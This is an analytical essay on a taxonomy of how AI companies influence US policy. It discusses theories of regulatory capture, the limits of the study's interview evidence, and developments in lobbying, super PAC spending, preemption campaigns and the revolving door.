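# The taxonomy of AI industry influence on policy by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande

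## What does the taxonomy count as regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture, a term from economics and political science, means that an industry has shaped public policy to its own advantage and the public is worse off. The textbook cases come from railways, trucking and airlines. Wei, Ezell and colleagues applied the idea to artificial intelligence in the United States in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (October 2024). They sorted the ways AI companies can influence policy into 15 "mechanisms" and asked policy experts, in 17 interviews, which ones companies were using. The paper covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems with a wide variety of uses rather than one narrow task. Its definition of industry includes AI developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud and chip suppliers, venture capital firms, trade associations and hired lobbyists.

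Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande wrote the paper. Wei, then at Harvard Law School and a fellow at the research organisation RAND, led the project and was its main writer. Ezell shared the data collection and conceptual work. Gabrieli and Deshpande coded the interview transcripts, and Deshpande also helped with analysis and editing. The paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in October 2024, and RAND published a research brief in December. A longer preprint contains the definitions and examples that the conference version leaves out. Wei and colleagues do not claim that industry has already captured US AI policy, and they warn readers against concluding that it has. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are less reserved. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they set out to map "industry interference and government complicity".

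### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

Most discussion of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has, in four ways. It can seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices.

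Cash is often the least attractive of these because every newcomer to the industry will claim a share. A barrier to entry keeps the gain among the firms already there. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner.

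On this account, such arrangements persist in democracies because each voter loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile, while the industry has a great deal at stake and can offer political parties votes and money.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were then taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where the average rail haul was longer, as one would expect if railways were using the limits against a rival. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit the political scientist Daniel Carpenter with another explanation. Rail hauls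 tend to be longer where the population is sparse, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern.

Carrigan and Coglianese also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that he assumed, without showing, that industry's interests conflict with the public's. An essay in ProMarket's series for the article's fiftieth anniversary rejects the "as a rule" thesis. According to the essay, regulators nearly always care whether a rule will have good consequences, so people who study regulation should ask what information reaches regulators and why they believe it.

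In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a process in which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The industry need not end up with more regulation. Firms can also press for weaker rules or feeble enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind. One of their examples is preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss present this as a plausible case of capture, not a proven one.

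They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests have reduced the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Stigler's followers tended to argue for deregulation once they found capture, but that argument fails if the capture is weak. It also fails if the capture is corrosive, since the problem is then too little regulation.

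Then there is the matter of proof, on which Carpenter and Moss are stricter than most of their predecessors. Their standard has these parts:

- An investigator must offer an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone else to show it to be wrong.
- The investigator must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- There must be evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

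Neither motive nor the fact that an industry profits from a rule can substitute for the last part. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would eventually come to share the railways' view. The letter establishes only that one interested observer expected capture to happen, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture.

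The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry into American air travel and admitted no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes nearest to meeting the full standard for capture, but even here they find the industry's role hard to prove.

In the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2013) calls the evidentiary standards of the capture literature "rather low". Generations of researchers have shown that the decisions of agencies and legislatures correlate with what industry wants. But this correlation may come from capture, from ordinary political representation, or from industry and the public happening to want the same policy.

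### The two-part definition

Wei and colleagues built their own definition of regulatory capture from Carpenter's work and two other sources. From Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of theoretical and empirical research, they take the point that capture, on any of the competing definitions, involves industry influence in the policy process. They cite a 2011 work by Wren-Lewis for the point that influence amounts to capture only when the resulting regulation unjustly puts private interests ahead of public ones.

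Under the taxonomy's definition, a case counts as regulatory capture only if a policy outcome goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms.

Suppose Congress required a federal licence to release a general-purpose AI model, and the largest developers successfully lobbied for a $50 million application fee. If the fee's main effect were to keep out smaller competitors, so that customers paid more for products that were no safer, the case would meet the taxonomy's conditions for regulatory capture.

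Now suppose that no company influenced the law, and that legislators copied the figure from another industry's licensing scheme without much thought. The harm is the same, and the largest developers still profit from it. Wei and colleagues would call this a policy failure, since they exclude from regulatory capture any outcome that arises without industry influence, even one that industry likes.

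Suppose the developers ask for the licence and get it, and the inspections that come with it keep dangerous models off the market. If this benefits the public more than the loss of competition harms it, there is no capture, even though industry got what it wanted. There is also no capture if the developers campaign for the fee and Congress turns them down, because they have only attempted to influence policy.

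The captured law and the botched one could have the same wording, winners and losers. Distinguishing them requires evidence of how Congress came to pass each one. Stigler's method could not distinguish them, because he held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

Telling the captured law from the beneficial one requires a judgement about the public interest, which Wei and colleagues deliberately do not make. They write that the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict, and they do not try to settle which outcomes properly count as capture. In a short article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one way to define the public interest, which is to take it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This helps when an agency drifts away from its statute. It is of little use for the invented licence, where the industry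 shaped the statute itself, or for a field in which Congress has not yet legislated. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, notes that Carpenter uses different indicators for "statutory" and "agency" capture. The difficulty of finding a benchmark for the public interest is one reason to keep the two apart.

Wei and colleagues also don't specify what a rule should be compared with. Suppose the licence does some good, but the developers talked Congress out of much stricter inspections. The public is better off than with no licence but worse off than it might have been. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. Wei and colleagues don't distinguish degrees of capture, but they list rules "too weak to protect the public" among its possible outcomes. This suggests that they too would compare a rule with the policy that the public interest calls for, and not only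 with having no policy. If so, a rule can benefit the public and still be a result of capture.

In other respects, Wei and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy than Carpenter and Moss's. A single outcome can be enough, whereas Carpenter and Moss require that industry has turned regulation in its favour "consistently or repeatedly". Carpenter and Moss also require intent. The formal definition in the AI paper requires only that the outcome result from industry influence, although the preprint's summary describes influence that companies exert "to achieve that policy outcome", which implies intent. The difference would matter most where officials favour an industry because they admire its leaders or move in the same circles. A company may have cultivated those ties on purpose or simply benefited from them, and only deliberate effort counts under Carpenter and Moss's standard.

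Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI policy have used "regulatory capture" only in Stigler's sense, for incumbents who support licensing to shut out new firms. Companies that oppose a rule can make that accusation against the companies that support it, and some have reason to. The taxonomy's definition also includes corrosive capture, so lobbying against a licence comes under the same scrutiny as lobbying for one. Most of the experts interviewed for the paper were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about barriers to entry.

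### Outcomes and mechanisms

Wei and colleagues divide the outcomes that can count as capture into three classes. Policy content covers what the rules require, such as a product standard that favours particular companies. Policy enforcement covers how officials apply the rules, as when an agency makes an exception for one firm. Governance structures are the arrangements for making or enforcing rules, and the examples include a poor federal policy that preempts state policies. A sound licensing law could therefore still lead to a captured outcome if the agency in charge never refuses a licence to a well-connected company.

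The 15 mechanisms are ways industry might bring about such outcomes. Direct mechanisms work on policymakers, including legislators, regulators, courts, White House offices and their staff. Indirect mechanisms work on people and bodies that policymakers listen to: academics and think tanks, the media, the public, and private regulators (private organisations that do regulatory work, such as auditors and standards-setting bodies). Wei and colleagues group the direct mechanisms into four families and put all the indirect ones into a fifth.

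Some of the taxonomy's channels have names that are broader than its definition of capture. For example, a company that pays for a professor's research is using the channel called "academic capture", but this counts as capture in the full sense only if the professor then influences policy and the public is worse off as a result. Wei and colleagues state this condition explicitly for all the indirect channels. They also treat bribes and private threats as less relevant to the United States, but keep both in the taxonomy.

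| Family | Route | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Direct | Advocacy; procedural obstruction |
| Incentive shaping | Direct | Donations, gifts, and bribes; private threats; revolving door |
| Information capture | Direct | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload |
| Cultural capture | Direct | Group identity; relationship networks; status |
| Indirect capture | Indirect | Academic capture; private regulator capture; public relations; media capture |

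## How strong is the interview evidence?

Wei and colleagues leave open which outcomes would harm the public, so their evidence is about the other half of the definition, industry influence. Most of it comes from 17 interviews they conducted online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning Kevin Wei worked from a set list of questions and added follow-ups. One interview was with a group, so more than 17 people took part, and all the counts are of interviews, not people.

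### The sample, the questions and the counts

Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and researchers, six with people in US civil society (mostly think tanks), three with EU think-tank staff and one with a policy expert at a UK think tank. The team found interviewees through their employers, published lists of AI policy experts, Google searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with different backgrounds and ideologies. They contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The list of roles also includes no one from a regulatory agency, a court or the White House, although the taxonomy treats all three as targets of influence.

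Wei first asked interviewees what goals AI regulation should serve, which industry actors take part in AI policy and what those actors want from it. Wei then showed the interviewees an early version of the taxonomy, a table of mechanisms, and asked what was missing and which mechanisms were "currently most relevant to AI policy". In follow-up questions, Wei asked for examples of the mechanisms and any safeguards against them. Gabrieli and Deshpande later coded the transcripts independently, and Wei and Ezell settled the disagreements.

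Agenda-setting (steering the problems and approaches that policymakers consider) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy (including lobbying and private meetings) in 13. Academic capture came up in 10, information management (selectively sharing, withholding or misrepresenting information) in 9, and status capture and media capture in 7 each. Four experts named donations and gifts. Procedural obstruction and information overload came up once each, and private threats never came up. The remaining five mechanisms each came up in three to six interviews.

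### What the experts feared

The experts named 14 goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Four goals came up only once. "Preventing harm" can justify very different laws, so the experts agreed on less than it might seem from those 15 interviews.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties shifted from AI developers to the businesses that deploy their models, and self-regulation in place of law. A researcher at an EU think tank pointed to industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

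Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them discounted it. An executive at a US think tank thought AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, but that reason no longer holds once they do. An economist at a think tank said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps newcomers out. But a costly licence could still stop a small firm that competes by adapting someone else's model.

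The experts also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A policy analyst thought that some sincerely put public health and safety first. Grantmakers at a foundation suggested that a large company may support rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular, for example with consumers' data. A former congressional staffer said, much like Stigler, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to match it. Because some experts described competitive motives like these, the small number of interviews about competition is weak evidence that companies weren't seeking an advantage over rivals.

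Enforcement came up less often, probably because no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The grantmakers worried that technology companies would carry old habits over to AI. They cited racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, and said that companies had sometimes broken existing rules for ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening.

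No expert suggested that companies were trying to change governance structures, a category in which Wei and colleagues include poor federal policies that preempt state ones. Birhane and colleagues mention that President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in 2025. Whether or not industry brought that about, the experts' silence in early 2024 was not a forecast, and Wei and colleagues disclaim any prediction.

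Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The counts therefore reflect perceived influence, not necessarily capture.

### What the counts can bear

It isn't entirely clear what a single count means. Wei and colleagues describe the mechanisms in their summary as ones that experts said industry was using, in the main text as ones that experts thought important, and in the chart caption as ones that experts "discussed". An expert can discuss a mechanism without thinking it important. Two experts, for example, brought up the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, to say that it was not currently a major issue.

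The question also allowed interviewees to name mechanisms that industry was "likely to use in the future". Wei then asked which ones were already in use, but the paper breaks down the answers only for donations and gifts, which four experts thought were important at the time and a fifth expected to become important. Wei also asked interviewees whether they had personally seen a mechanism in action. Knowing how many had would help separate firsthand accounts from hearsay, but the paper does not report the number.

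Interviewees saw a table of mechanisms, and people who read such a list will name some that they would not have thought of unprompted. This probably raised the counts generally, but it cannot by itself explain why agenda-setting came up 15 times and information overload once. A bigger problem is that the table changed during the study, as the team added examples, clarifications and mechanisms that earlier interviewees had suggested. The only source cited for the procedural obstruction category is an employee of an EU think tank, who was also the only expert to raise it. If the team added the category because of that interview, everyone who spoke to Wei earlier saw a table without it, so its count of one means very little.

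The mechanisms also differ in breadth. Agenda-setting includes framing a problem, stressing some data over others and setting priorities, so almost any argument a company makes to an official could qualify. A private threat is much narrower, and the sample did not include the regulators who would receive one. Academic capture may have come up more often because of who was interviewed. Fifteen of the 17 interviews were with people in research, think tanks, advocacy or philanthropy, who see industry money in their own field at first hand. That may make them the best witnesses to it, or it may make them notice it more than other kinds of influence.

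None of this evidence measures how much industry affected policy. An interviewee from a technical research organisation called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", but another expert's passing mention of a mechanism would count just as much in the tally. The interviewees could not say how well public relations campaigns worked. Carpenter's standard of proof requires evidence that industry's actions plausibly caused a shift in policy, which a tally of mentions cannot provide.

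Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random and could be unrepresentative. They defend its size by citing other studies that reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes, with the same number of interviews or fewer. This is a reasonable defence of the list of mechanisms, but not of the frequencies, because a sample can include every theme in the wrong proportions. The paper also doesn't report when new mechanisms stopped appearing in the interviews. Procedural obstruction depended on just one of the 17, which suggests that an eighteenth interview might have added another mechanism.

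Their second defence is that few people worked on AI regulation in early 2024. That is fair, and 17 interviews covered more of the field then than they would today, but a sample from a small field can still be unrepresentative. Even if the sample were random, 7 mentions in 17 interviews would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 67 percent of all experts, and 10 mentions would give about 33 to 82 percent. So the gap between media capture and academic capture could easily be due to chance.

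The best argument for using interviews is that most information about industry influence is not public. A researcher who wants to know what happens at private dinners has to ask people who attend them. Anonymity probably made the interviewees franker, but it also stops anyone else from checking what they said. The team looked for corroboration in news reports, research and public records, but they found this material through targeted Google searches, which are better at finding examples of a mechanism than at showing that it is rare.

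Wei and colleagues report no statistic for agreement between the two coders, but they say that agreement was very high and the coding fairly easy. This is plausible, since interviewees were often pointing at a named row in a table. But the coders only had to decide whether each of 15 mechanisms appeared in each of 17 transcripts, so the share of matching decisions would have been easy to publish.

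The interviews are good evidence that informed observers saw agenda-setting and advocacy as major channels of influence in early 2024. They are much weaker evidence for the order of the mechanisms ranked below those two.

### Two other ways of counting

Wei and colleagues also reviewed the literature. They searched for English-language texts that contained both a term such as "AI policy" and a term such as "regulatory capture", and found 255. Ezell kept 120 of these and coded them alone. A few sentences could be enough for a text to qualify, and the team warns that the review is less rigorous than a systematic one. The table shows the review's results next to the interview counts for the 12 mechanisms that can be compared.

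| Mechanism | Interviews (of 17) | Articles (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | 27 |
| Advocacy | 13 | 25 |
| Academic capture | 10 | 17 |
| Information management | 9 | 29 |
| Status | 7 | 1 |
| Media capture | 7 | 0 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | 4 |
| Revolving door | 3–6 | 8 |
| Private regulator capture | 3–6 | 29 |
| Group identity | 3–6 | 5 |
| Relationship networks | 3–6 | 5 |
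| Public relations | 3–6 | 0 |

The four mechanisms that experts named most often are also among the five most common in the literature. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the interviews had been independent of the literature review. The team used the review to write their definitions and to prepare examples for the interviews, so the experts were partly responding to ideas from the literature.

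The mismatches between the literature and the interviews are more informative. Private regulator capture ties for first place in the literature but came up in at most six interviews. Most of the articles mentioned capture only briefly, as a warning attached to a broader policy proposal, and anyone who proposes private audits has good reason to warn that companies might capture the auditors. In the interviews, Wei asked the experts mainly about what companies were already doing.

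Status shows the opposite pattern, appearing in seven interviews and one article. People who watch officials meet famous executives can see deference that rarely appears in print. The experts also saw "status" listed in the table, whereas Ezell usually had to infer the mechanism from an article's text.

Birhane and colleagues applied their taxonomy of 27 mechanisms to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a set that experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. In their summary, the leading patterns are "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

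Narrative capture is close to agenda-setting, so both studies rank the framing of regulation at or near the top. The category is also very broad in both. Birhane and colleagues' version covers 10 of their 27 mechanisms, from sponsoring research and events to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and Wei and colleagues would classify some of these as academic capture or public relations.

Elusion of law has no counterpart among Wei and colleagues' mechanisms. A company does not influence a policymaker just by ignoring a copyright statute. It may do so later, if officials get used to the violation and change the law or stop enforcing it. The economist in the interviews described this process as an "Uber model" of disrupting taxi commissions until they have to legalise the newcomer. The selection of articles probably mattered as well, because Birhane and colleagues chose the Reuters reports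 by filtering headlines for words that included "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies, which would favour stories about legal disputes.

How often a study finds lobbying can depend heavily on its sources. Birhane and colleagues found it in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Advocacy came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. The two studies' categories don't match exactly, since Birhane and colleagues count private meetings separately, but the most likely explanation is that specialists look for lobbying while a wire service reports events such as summits and lawsuits. A low count in the news is therefore poor evidence that lobbying is rare.

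Birhane and colleagues did publish how often their annotators agreed. Two people read each of the 100 articles. Before discussion, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Sorting news stories into 27 categories is harder than noting which row of a table an expert has picked, so these figures don't show that Wei and colleagues' coding was unreliable, but they do show why a reader would want an agreement figure for it.

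The two teams also mean different things by capture. Birhane and colleagues label conduct as a capture mechanism without showing that a policy changed or that the public was worse off as a result, and they found at least one such mechanism in 89 of the 100 articles. They state that the study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture", and they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their data support the narrower claim that articles about AI regulation often describe the kinds of conduct on their list.

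## How do companies influence officials through contact, money, jobs and status?

### Lobbying and private meetings

Advocacy came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues define it as taking part directly in policymaking to inform or persuade officials. It includes lobbying, private meetings, testimony at hearings and court briefs.

Much of this influence happens through social contact. Interviewees described salon dinners and panel events, and one said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. If so, access goes to whoever can afford to keep asking. A congressional staffer said that industry lobbied much more than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that is consistent with this. It found that industry organisations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington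 in 2023.

Companies also lobby through trade associations. Interviewees said these associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Larger members may have more control over an association's positions, so officials may mistake the views of a few big firms for an industry consensus. Interviewees also thought governments were often very deferential to industry.

Lobbying has grown a great deal since the interviews. Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests, as Moore (2026) describes in *AI Boom on K Street*. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier.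 The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. But these totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. In the previous quarter, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying firms' AI-related revenue is a better guide to AI lobbying. Washington firms earned $53 million of it in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent in a year, and more than 100 clients had hired lobbyists for the first time, according to Oprysko (2026) in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. With so many new clients, higher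 spending does not necessarily mean more pressure in one direction.

Federal disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the position it took. This is a serious gap because many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, according to press reports that Wei and colleagues cite.

Whether this contact is a problem depends partly on how officials use it. In *Debatable* (2026), Chalfant asked people on several sides about this. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that governments know too little about AI to ask the right questions, so rules they wrote without industry would fail or do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, wanted officials to collect as much information from companies as they can, but thought companies should not write the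 rules. Both want officials to hear from industry, but an official who depends on a company to explain the technology may find it hard to judge that company's draft of a law.

Procedural obstruction means deliberately using procedure to slow officials down, for example by repeatedly suing an agency. Only one interviewee raised it, suggesting that some companies might be delaying the work of bodies that set AI standards.

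### Donations and the rival super PACs

The taxonomy's category of donations and gifts covers contributions to elected officials' campaigns and personal gifts to officials or their staff. Four interviewees called it important in early 2024. One cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. This expert said many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Gifts can also be intangible, such as a prestigious speaking invitation that falls below the threshold of any ethics policy.

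The sums have since grown. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Wei and colleagues evidently meant to include this kind of spending, since they discuss the Andreessen Horowitz announcement under this heading, but their definition, read literally, excludes it because the money never reaches a campaign.

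The $180 million also combines money from two opposing networks. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First Action, a non-profit with affiliated super PACs, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super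 PAC*.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan puts Public First's spending in support at about $15 million, while a New York Post story by Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, puts spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups at $10 million. On either figure, Bores's side spent more and lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters or future members of Congress think of regulation.

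The rest of the election gives no clearer evidence that the money worked. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries by early July. But a group can achieve a high success rate by backing likely winners, and in the general election Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

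Donors may still gain if the winners remember who helped them, or if other politicians take note. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. Leading the Future is following that example. NOTUS, a news site, quotes Bores comparing the AI spending to a venture capital investment whose returns "could be trillions".

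The two networks have different political programmes, but their positions are closer than their advertisements suggest. Both support some safeguards and the protection of children online. Leading the Future even endorsed the final RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The network opposed Bores largely because he had wanted the stronger version. That revision is a better place to look for capture than the primary, because it changed a law in the direction that part of the industry preferred. An investigator would still have to show that companies caused the change. Hochul's revisions also brought the law closer to California's, which could have been a sufficient reason for making them.

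### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic's support for regulation is meant to shut out competitors. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat now at a think tank, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The columnist Timothy Carney goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), arguing that industry doesn't need to capture the rules because big business created them.

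The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic has published its own safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring all large developers to publish one would place little extra burden on it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies generally have this motive.

Anthropic explained that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to groups opposing regulation, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. A spokesman for the political group told CNBC that it could use Anthropic's first $20 million only to educate the public about AI policy. This restriction limits the group less than it seems to, because the gift frees the group's other money for other purposes.

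The better defence against the charge of hindering competitors is the content of the laws. Stigler's barrier to entry works by burdening new firms, but the RAISE Act's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). A start-up is exempt, and OpenAI and Google can easily afford to comply, so the charge is weak for a law of this kind. It would be much stronger for a costly licence that every developer needed, and Anthropic's support for laws like the RAISE Act does not show that it wants such a licence.

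### The campaign to override state laws

The interviewees didn't mention preemption in early 2024, when states had passed hardly any laws on general-purpose AI, so there was little to override. By 2026 it was the industry's most consistent demand. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Leading the Future and a newer group, Innovation Council Action, have campaigned for a national framework.

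Powerful government officials support the campaign. President Trump backed it in a 2025 executive order, although an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

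Congress has not agreed to preempt state AI laws. The Senate stripped a preemption provision from a bill, and CNBC reported in July 2026 that Republicans had tried and failed several times to pass one. Public First Action has fought these attempts, though its head, Brad Carson, would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI. None had become law by 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws.

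Under the taxonomy, the campaign in Congress is an attempt at influence that has so far failed. If it succeeds, the content of the federal law will matter most. A strong national standard could serve the public better than a patchwork of state laws, but a law that cancelled state rules and put little in their place might well be an example of the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe.

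### Private threats

Wei and colleagues define a private threat as an explicit or implicit threat of a lawsuit, bad publicity or some other harm, intended to stop a policy from being adopted or enforced. Their examples include a regulator who declines to investigate a company for fear that it will sue. No interviewee reported such threats in AI policy.

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, the AI policy group Encode, said publicly that OpenAI had asked for private communications about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group.

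Even on Calvin's account, the subpoenas fit the category of private threats poorly, because those threats must target a policymaker and Encode is an advocacy group. The taxonomy's indirect mechanisms don't cover the case either, because they involve winning people over rather than intimidating critics. If legal pressure does keep advocacy groups out of policy debates, the taxonomy needs another category for it.

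Election spending against individual legislators fits the definition better. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the super PACs, told NPR that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Losing office is a negative consequence, and the message can be implicit. The message is hardly private, but only the name, not the rest of the definition, requires secrecy. An investigator would still need evidence that the spending was meant to deter legislators and not just to defeat one candidate.

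A successful threat would be hard to detect because legislators would simply not introduce the bill. The visible cases suggest that threats do not always work. Fiefia, for example, kept promoting AI regulation, made an issue of AI super PAC money and won his June race for the Utah Senate.

### The revolving door

Many AI companies have hired lobbying firms that employ former congressional technology staff. Interviewees described such moves between government and industry as pervasive in Congress. A former official brings contacts and knows how a law came to be written. The prospect of a well-paid job may also influence officials before they leave, though none of the interviewees' examples shows this.

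Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, O lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but as one of the largest companies in the field, it might have had two anyway.

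Wei and colleagues include industry-funded government posts under the same heading. Companies have helped pay for technical staff in some congressional offices that lack the money to hire them. One interviewee said that technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because of industry influence, or because staff who understand the technology recognise unworkable proposals.

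The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Some did not yet consider it a major issue but expected it to become one once agencies had rules to interpret, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency read a single line. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

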